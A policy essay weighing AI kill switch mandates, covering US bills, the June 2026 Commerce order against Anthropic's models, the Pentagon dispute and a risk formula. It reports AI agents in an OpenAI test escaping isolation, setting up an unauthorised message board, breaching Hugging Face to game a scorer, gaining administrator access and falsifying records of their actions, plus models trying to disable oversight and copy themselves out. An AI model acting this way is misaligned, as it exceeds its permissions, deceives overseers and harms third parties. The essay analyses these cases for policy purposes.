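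Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches. A developer can block a criminal who is using its model through an ordinary account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several organisations to act at once, probably with more disruption. Before ordering anything, officials would have to find out where the incident was coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that measure and how to reach them. Attackers as well as officials could use a public list of verified contacts to reach these people, so it would be safer to keep the list confidential.

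### What the critics say about security

University of Florida lawyers and technologists, writing in the Washington Examiner against the House bill, would prefer the law to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. These aims are sensible and compatible with a mandate. A kill switch bill could require all three for the switch itself, and the House bill's main weakness is that it does not require them.

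Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill to solve cyber intrusions quickly. He thought officials were far more likely to misuse it or create problems nobody could anticipate. His warning is mainly about poor judgement, and he does not describe how a hacker would gain control.

Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. This argument is relevant to sabotage because, under the House bill, a company could have all four required abilities while protecting them with one shared password. Customers might assume that a legally required mechanism was secure. Thierer uses the argument to oppose any mandate, but it could equally support a stricter one.

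Klaassen and Frazier complained in October that lawmakers had not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. The House bill answers these questions better than the rival bills. It names the official who gives the order, defines the incidents that justify one and lists what companies must be able to stop. It does not cover the people inside the company, although an attacker would probably try to deceive them first.

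Other critics doubt that the switch would work at all. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says capable models may know they can be switched off, and may copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch. It reports that models have already attempted all three. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

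The bill might not cover a repeat of the July intrusion that its sponsors cite. All four kinds of covered incident exclude events during "structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines one form of such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models escaped, while OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was a test. A clearer definition would avoid this dispute during an emergency.

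### How the sponsors and supporters reply

The sponsors' main argument is that no law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to stop those models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also cites June's improvised export order against Anthropic and an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement.

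Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, compares kill switches to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win more customers. If he is right, many companies would build a kill switch without a law. A mandate would still matter for any company tempted to skip it to save money.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which also supports the bill, cites tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Semafor cites the same kinds of behaviour as a reason to doubt the switch. This evidence gives developers a reason to want a way to stop a model, but it also suggests that they would have to use it early, before the model had spread. An early shutdown would leave less time to check whether an order was genuine, unless the company and the department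 had agreed on a procedure in advance.

Lieu denies that the bill would slow development. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an account of a television interview on 6 August, he compares the requirement to crash testing for cars. The comparison works for the cost of compliance but not for security, because a crash test doesn't give anyone a way to stop the car after it's sold.

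He also accepted that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies could keep running despite an emergency order, whether genuine or forged. A hospital worried about sabotage might keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup. Lieu said he might later include open-weight models in an "alert system".

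None of the supporters quoted in the announcement addresses the possibility that a hacker could seize a kill switch. The bill partly reduces this risk because each company would have its own mechanism, which limits how much a single theft could disable. It has no comparable protection for federal orders. The most useful additions would be a secure channel for orders, a second official's signature, a rule that companies must verify an order before acting on it, and regular tests. Tests and verification would take some time and money but no new technology.

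### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The House bill was still in committee in late November. If it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce it. Kennedy's bill faces the same deadline. Paul's objection blocked only the fast route, and the Senate could still debate the bill in the ordinary way. Feldgoise and colleagues still described the mandates as proposals on 12 November. They also link to a kill switch bill from Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican.

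Newsom's executive order took effect without a vote but does not require any company to build a kill switch. In Britain, the government refused to back a kill switch measure.

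## What if the danger comes from whoever lawfully controls the switch?

Authentication does not protect against someone who is entitled to use the switch. If a government or supplier decides to cut off a hospital, its order passes every check. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had feared that a supplier could use similar power, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models in wartime.

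Officials in Washington may see such an order as a security measure, but a bank in Frankfurt loses the service just as it would in a criminal attack. Guarding the keys better doesn't help the bank, because it only makes the holder's control more secure. Threshold authorisation doesn't help either if all the key-holders work for the same government.

### How one letter withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

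The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports 90 minutes' notice, while Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.

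Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amazon Web Services, which offers Anthropic's models, revoked access in every region at Anthropic's request, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Anthropic's older models kept working.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and later said Amazon researchers had found it.

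The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was mainly to ask Fable 5 to read code and repair its flaws. In one case the model had also written code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could do the same. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but most of the models it named were publicly available, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

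Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the government had evaluated the risk itself and had not acted on the basis of a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, but together they leave the case for a worldwide ban unclear. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

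On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

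By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models.

### Effects abroad

People who defend computer systems suffered the clearest loss. Axios reported that the withdrawal had set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. More than 100 security experts, led by Alex Stamos, asked Washington to lift the ban, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter aspicts. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the ban could also hurt the United States, because attackers can enter American networks through a weaker partner abroad.

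In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim warned of far-reaching consequences for European and British hospitals, energy providers and banks. She was making a prediction, not reporting an outage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it, and those that did could go back to an older Claude model. The same letter would do far more damage if it covered a model that hospitals had used for a year.

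The case shows that a government order can get AI models withdrawn even when the service has no purpose-built kill switch. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving a letter, which suggests that a convincing forgery might have the same effect. But nobody forged this order or stole a key, so the case is not evidence about hacking.

It also complicates the argument for more precise shutdown tools. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, only foreigners would have lost both models, and American customers would have had much less reason to press for a reversal. Precise tools would therefore reduce the total harm, but could also make it politically easier to cut off foreign users alone.

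### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

Lawyers questioned the order on three points:

1. **Is the model a controlled item?** Export law covers "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. Model weights would fit the law better, but people who use a hosted model never receive them.
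2. **Is using the model an export?** The export-control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked this power.
3. **Does the rule cover every foreigner?** Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals.

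Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. Giving a foreigner source code in the United States can count as an export, but giving them object code does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Commerce Department could argue that foreigners might likewise use a model's answers to train a copy of it. But the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code an export, so it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

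Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was less dismissive. He thought the authority was plausible because some answers might themselves be information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But he doubted that this could justify banning all foreign use unless Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was in dispute.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the order a week later, so customers regained access to the models through Anthropic's negotiations rather than a court ruling.

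The R Street Institute asked in *The Fable Fiasco* whether the government now had a kill switch for American AI companies whenever a flaw came to light. Kessler came close to saying yes when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied with what was only a request, which suggests that a government known to be willing to use this power may not need to issue many orders.

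### The Pentagon's fear of its own supplier

The US military had already argued with Anthropic about who should control a model in use. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to insist on "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and Anthropic refused.

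Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Pentagon official conceded that Claude would be hard for the military to replace quickly, because other companies were behind in specialised government uses.

In court, the government argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter its technology during military operations. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied this in a declaration on 20 March, writing that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology" (AI News, *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals* reports his explanation that a contractor runs Claude on a secure government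 system with no connection to outside networks, so Anthropic has no remote kill switch or backdoor and cannot push unauthorised updates.

Anthropic repeated the point in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April. It argued that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors, and that Hegseth was using it to punish the company for its public statements and its position in contract talks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) notes the further argument that the Pentagon could test the models before deploying them.

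Ramasamy had a strong incentive to play down Anthropic's power, but the Pentagon could check most of his claims because its own contractor ran the machines. His account is a good answer to the fear of a remote shutdown, but less so to the fear of alteration, since a supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. Testing should reveal a refusal that the supplier has announced, but might miss a hidden one that occurs only in rare circumstances.

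The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no remote switch.

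Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had struck down the designation under the other law, which requires an "adversary". She found that the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic after the designation was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because the law it was applying did not require a bad motive.

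The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic said afterwards that it was considering seeking further review, and Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision.

Neither court had an example of Anthropic switching off a military system. But the dispute shows that a customer who runs a model on an isolated network still depends on its supplier for which tasks the model will perform and for the next version.

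### Have foreign customers changed suppliers?

The June shutdown alarmed American allies. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the shutdown had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called it a "wake-up call" and described access to advanced AI as critical infrastructure. The lawyers writing in Mondaq warned that Britain's national security and economy were exposed if a foreign government could cut off technology by sending a letter. They added that regulators could now penalise an essential business that had not planned for such a cutoff.

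Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagreed with the European reading. He argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. American customers lost the models too, which supports his view of the motive. However, a European hospital planning for an outage has to consider what Washington can do as well as what it meant to do in June.

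Evidence that customers changed suppliers is much harder to find. The reactions to the shutdown were mostly speeches, warnings and calls for investment. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the episode strengthened the political case for European companies such as France's Mistral, but that doesn't show that customers switched to them. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, says Chinese competitors are gaining ground, which could be due as much to better or cheaper models as to lost trust.

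The best-documented change in purchasing was the Pentagon's removal of Claude. It shows that fear of a supplier's control can end a large contract, though Lin found that the government's real aim was to make an example of a critic.

British banks show how difficult it might be to switch to a non-American supplier. In late May they were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and OpenAI offered nine of them its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's model is also American, so the same government could restrict it.

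Nvidia and other opponents of mandates predict that an American kill switch would drive foreign buyers away. For hosted models, the effect would probably be small, because foreign customers already know that Washington can cut them off without a kill switch. A mandate with narrow grounds for a shutdown might even reassure them a little. Chips are different because Washington can't now stop them after delivery. A mandated switch would give foreign buyers good reason to look for chips without one. China's summons of Nvidia in 2025 showed that a rival government can exploit this fear without proof that a switch exists.

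### How could others restrain the holder?

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for restricting advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the June order. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate security risks and for remedies short of a shutdown.

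Standards would need to define what counts as dangerous. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure. Officials would need to check such scores themselves, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

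**Shared control between states.** Petrie proposes having several regulators sign chip licences, and those regulators could come from different countries. If the United States, the European Union and Britain each held a key, and any two could renew a chip's licence, no single government could stop the chip by refusing to sign. This would be much less effective for a hosted model, because the US government could ignore the shared system and order the hosting company's American staff to stop the model from answering requests.

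Sharing control also slows an emergency shutdown, because a second government has to refuse renewals too. It would want to see the evidence, which the first might consider too secret to share. In June the Commerce Department did not even have other American departments review its order. Countries outside the group would still be exposed to a joint decision by its members.

If the Commerce Department had given Anthropic the 14 days' notice that Anderson and Fuloria proposed for smart meters, the order would have taken effect on 26 June, four days before Lutnick lifted it. If the talks had moved as quickly without the pressure of a shutdown, customers might have lost Fable 5 for four days or not at all. But if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, attackers would have had two weeks to use it. A notice period of a few hours would give attackers less time and still let a hospital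 switch to its fallback in an orderly way.

**Judicial approval.** Courts can restrain a government, but often slowly. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations on 9 March. It won a temporary block on one of them after 17 days, but waited more than five months for a final ruling from Judge Lin and more than six for the appeals court. The June order lasted only 18 days, so even a successful lawsuit might not have brought relief before it ended. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness because a company must obey an order while it appeals.

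A judge could instead approve an order in advance. This might take a few hours if a judge were always on call, and longer if the evidence were highly technical. To avoid that delay, Congress could let officials act at once but make the order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. Under such a rule, the June shutdown would have ended after three days unless the government had persuaded a judge to confirm the order. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so the government would have had to prepare a better case.

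Advance approval protects users only as far as the law does. The two rulings on Anthropic show how much can depend on a statute's definition of risk. An American judge might also give little weight to a European hospital's interests unless Congress required otherwise.

**Local copies.** A customer gets the most protection by running its own copy of a model on machines it controls and can disconnect, as the Pentagon's contractor did with Claude. Few AI companies will hand over their best models on those terms. Rozenshtein also considers model weights the clearest fit for export controls, so Washington could block delivery of an American model more easily than it could restrict remote use. An open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded avoids both problems, but may be less capable.

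The drawback of this protection is greatest in an emergency, because no central order can stop the copies. If they turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to find every organisation running one and persuade each to switch it off, possibly in several countries. Legislators could avoid this by also requiring a kill switch in the chips, but customers would again depend on whoever controlled the chips.

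Many businesses can't afford any of this, and Mondaq suggests cheaper precautions. A business can use an older model where it is good enough, since governments are more likely to restrict the newest and most powerful ones. That would have worked in June. It can also negotiate compensation for a suspension or buy insurance against one, though neither will keep the service running.

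## Does the added security risk outweigh the protection?

The added risk probably outweighs the protection for a shutdown switch built into every advanced chip, at least for now, but probably not for a switch that staff operate by hand inside a data centre. Hosted services are a closer call because their operators can already stop them, so a mandate would add little risk or protection. These are judgements, since nobody knows how likely a dangerous AI incident is or how much damage a malicious shutdown would do, but a simple formula shows which unknowns matter most.

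### Comparing the two risks

A mandate reduces expected harm if

(added chance that a needed shutdown works) × (yearly chance of a dangerous AI incident) × (cost of the incident)

is greater than

(added yearly chance of malicious triggering) × (cost of the resulting outage).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a mandate raises the chance of a successful shutdown by 30 percentage points, that a successful shutdown would prevent an incident costing $500 billion, and that a malicious shutdown would cost $2 billion. If the incident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the mandate saves an average of $1.5 billion a year (0.3 × 0.01 × $500 billion). The risk of a malicious shutdown would cancel out that saving only if the mandate raised its yearly chance by at least 75 percentage points. If the incident has a 0.1% chance, the break-even increase is 7.5 points. In both cases, the increase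 has to be 75 times the chance of the incident, because 0.3 × 500 ÷ 2 = 75.

That margin depends on the figures chosen, and others that are just as easy to defend reverse the answer. The last column below shows how likely malicious triggering can be, as a multiple of the likelihood of the incident, before the mandate does more harm than good. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Added chance of success | Cost of incident | Cost of outage | Break-even ratio |
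|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 points | $500 billion | $2 billion | 75 |
| Operators can already stop most incidents | 3 points | $500 billion | $2 billion | 7.5 |
| The same, with a smaller incident | 3 points | $50 billion | $2 billion | 0.75 |
| One attack stops chips everywhere | 30 points | $500 billion | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| The same, but operators can already stop most incidents | 3 points | $500 billion | $200 billion | 0.075 |

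With a ratio of 0.75, the mandate does net harm even if malicious triggering is only as likely as the incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order over an incident that caused $100 million in damage. With that figure and the others from the original example, the ratio is 0.015, so malicious triggering would have to be about 67 times rarer than the incident for the protection to outweigh the risk. Even a legitimate shutdown costing $2 billion would do more damage than the incident. For incidents of this size, only narrow measures such as suspending an account make sense.

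People who fear a much worse outcome would use a much larger estimate of the harm. Barnett and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. If the incident is that bad, a mandate that makes a successful shutdown even slightly more likely outweighs almost any outage. The disagreement is then about whether anyone could shut down such a system at all, and a larger estimate of the harm doesn't help to answer that.

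### What operators can already do

Only the protection that a mandate adds counts against the added security risk. If an operator can already stop its models, a law requiring it to keep that ability adds little. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best test of this argument.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, and seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how an automated scorer would mark their tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*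 (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

OpenAI had weeks of warning before it began stopping the tests of its AI agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. It opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the board was. They had the affected system rebuilt, and testing resumed. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day.

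By then the attack on Hugging Face was over. The last action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The team stopped the attack without having any control over the AI carrying it out.

OpenAI could have stopped the tests before the breach but didn't realise it needed to, so a legal duty to have a kill switch would have made almost no difference. Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although this estimate may be generous because the company refined its monitors while studying the incident.

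The formula can account for this by splitting the chance of a successful shutdown into its parts. Suppose an operator has a 50% chance of noticing an incident in time and an 80% chance of then deciding to stop the system, and the mechanism works 90% of the time. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. A mandate that made the mechanism 99% reliable would add 3.6 percentage points. Raising the chance of noticing to 80% would add 21.6 points, six times as much, without creating a new way to shut anything down.

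Organisations have also stopped risky work without being legally required to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one evaluation took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

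Supporters of a mandate can reply that AISI has no customers or competitors. A company under commercial pressure may notice a danger and carry on anyway, and a government power to order a shutdown would help in that case. But officials can't order a shutdown of something they haven't heard about. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and the attack on Hugging Face took less than five days.

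An operator that can stop its models today could lose that ability as it runs them at more sites and lets agents work for longer. A mandate would then preserve protection that might otherwise disappear. This is a better argument for a mandate than the July incident.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a dangerous incident and a failed shutdown as separate events, but one attacker may cause both. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no attempt to block a shutdown, but an agent with that much control over the machines it runs on is much better placed to try.

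The agents also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that some falsification succeeded in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsification was small in scale, and the agents whose reasoning they read were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But human overseers depend on the same kind of record to decide whether to stop a system.

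Suppose a mandate raises the chance of stopping an accident by 30 percentage points but doesn't help in attacks that also disable the switch. If such attacks account for 80% of the expected damage, the average benefit is only 6 points, and the break-even ratio in the original example falls from 75 to 15.

Several providers may also go down at once, for example if an attacker finds a flaw in shutdown software they all use. Suppose one malicious shutdown in ten stops every leading provider and costs $100 billion. The average cost of a malicious shutdown is then 0.9 × $2 billion + 0.1 × $100 billion, or $11.8 billion. Combined with the previous correction, this lowers the ratio to about 2.5.

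A good fallback reduces the harm from losing an AI system. When Hugging Face began investigating the July attack, it turned to leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The company had effectively lost its hosted AI during an emergency, as it might if a kill switch were used, but could still do the work. A hospital without its own AI engineers would find it much harder to switch to a fallback.

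The comparison should also include mistaken and ill-judged shutdown orders, which involve no attacker. If a mandate led to one unnecessary $2 billion shutdown every four years, the average cost would be $500 million a year, a third of the $1.5 billion saving in the original example.

### How AI progress affects both sides

Malicious triggering is becoming more likely as AI gets better at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

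AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder test, Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of "just over five hours", which may refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

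The models' goal was to gain administrator control of the research part of the simulated company's network. An intruder who gained the same control at a real AI developer might be able to use its shutdown tools, so a kill switch that administrators can reach from the ordinary company network is probably not worth the risk.

These tests don't show how likely a breach is in a given year. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or could evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post, however, quotes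 AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Outside attackers can't easily get a leading hosted model without its safeguards, but they can download open-weight models. In AISI's internal cyber tests, these lagged the best models by six to ten months in 2025. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open-weight models may not match the leading models' most recent jumps in capability. If they do, attackers may have a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra well before engineers could deploy a mandated chip switch.

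AI cyber capabilities are improving so quickly that there is little time to fix a weak kill switch design. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the longest estimates rest on only six tasks, so the recent figures are very uncertain.

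Attackers may not need such advanced help. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The agency also expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years, probably by hostile states. It received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the rise may be because victims have become better at recognising them.

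The same progress makes a dangerous incident more likely. If the chances of an incident and of malicious triggering both quadruple, the mandate's expected benefit and expected cost also quadruple, so the break-even ratio doesn't change. The ratio falls when AI becomes harder to stop or when people depend on it more. Suppose more capable models cut the added chance of success from 30 points to 10, the cost of an incident doubles to $1 trillion, and heavier dependence raises the cost of an outage from $2 billion to $20 billion. The ratio falls from 75 to 5. The mandate would still be worthwhile if malicious triggering were twice as likely as an incident, but not if it were ten times as likely.

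Defenders benefit from AI too. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. An operator could therefore have a model attack its kill switch before anyone else does. This helps most when the operator can fix the flaws the model finds, which is possible in software but not in a finished chip.

Faster attacks also leave less time for people to approve a shutdown. On 11 July hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours of learning about a way in. OpenAI is now working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe incidents. These would react sooner, but an attacker who deceived the monitoring system could then cause a shutdown without also deceiving a person.

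The harm from a false alarm depends on what gets shut down. Halting an internal test wastes some computing time, but halting a public service could leave hospitals without it. The July attack came from an internal test, where an automatic shutdown would have done little harm. An operator could therefore automate shutdowns for its own research and still require two people to approve stopping a service that customers rely on.

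### Hosted services, data centres and chips

The strongest argument for a mandate on hosted services is that it would reach the one careless developer that hasn't built or tested a proper way to stop its models, without creating a shared switch. But it would add little protection at other developers, and once officials could order shutdowns, attackers could try to forge those orders. The law also would not reach every dangerous model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that American law "does not govern Chinese systems". If half of the expected damage comes from models outside the law's reach, the added protection is halved.

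For hosted services, a mandate would probably add slightly more protection than risk, but only if it required monitoring, regular tests and verified orders. Requiring only a switch would do little about the failures that allowed the July attack, and could easily add more risk than protection.

Data centres offer protection that does not depend on the developer's network. If an intruder or an AI system has taken over that network, the developer's shutdown command may fail, but a technician can still disconnect the power. Barnett and colleagues give restrictions at data centres their highest rating for technological readiness, meaning that there are no technical obstacles. They give software controls their lowest rating and warn that these may be easier to subvert. Haigh advises taking systems offline if they don't need internet access, and a hand-operated switch does not need it. A remote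 attacker would therefore have to deceive or recruit someone in the building.

Opponents can point out that operators can already cut the power, and that this crude measure would not stop a model running at several sites. A law might also require a remote control so that officials could stop all the sites at once, but controlling the power remotely would remove the main advantage of cutting it on site. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulations, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The simulated network was undefended, but a remote switch for a data centre's power supply would depend on similar technology.

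In 2010 Congress considered giving the federal government a central "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. According to Reason, the effort was abandoned partly over fears for free speech and partly because the switch could create a single point of failure. Mandating hand-operated switches, with contact lists and regular drills, avoids most of that second problem. This would add less protection than a remote system in an emergency involving dozens of sites, but it would also add very little risk, which gives it the best balance of the three options.

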